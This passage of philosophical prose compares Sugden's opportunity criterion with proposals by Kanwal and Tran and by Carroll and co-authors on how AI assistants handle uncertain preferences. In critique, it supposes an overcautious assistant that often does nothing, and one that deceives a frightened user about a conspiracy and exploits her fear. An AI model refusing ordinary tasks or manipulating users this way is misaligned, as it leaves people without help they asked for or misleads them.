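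They would also limit how much conflict the assistant may create between a person's immediate wants, goals and values. Sugden doesn't regard such conflict as a defect. He would have more sympathy with their proposal that, when a person's preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, the assistant should preserve her future options instead of committing her to a guess about what she wants. But if Ruth's preferences never settle, that assistant might never book the train, whereas under Sugden's approach it can book it as soon as she asks.

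An even more cautious rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and co-authors, allows an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. This is close to Sugden's rule for ranking Joe's lottery options. Kanwal and Tran object that an assistant following the cautious rule would often do nothing. Sugden's rule doesn't have this problem, because Joe makes the choice and the rule only compares the options open to him.

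The standard of fair dealing that Sugden developed with Lyons covers some of what the opportunity criterion misses. If an assistant tells a frightened user that a glitch proves a conspiracy, it breaks that standard by misleading her, and perhaps by exploiting her fear, whatever her true values are.

But an honest assistant can change people too. If it keeps showing Ruth quiet hotels because she once chose one, she may come to dislike busy streets even though no one deceived her. A rival assistant might show her other kinds of hotels, as long as she can take her records with her and still thinks to ask.
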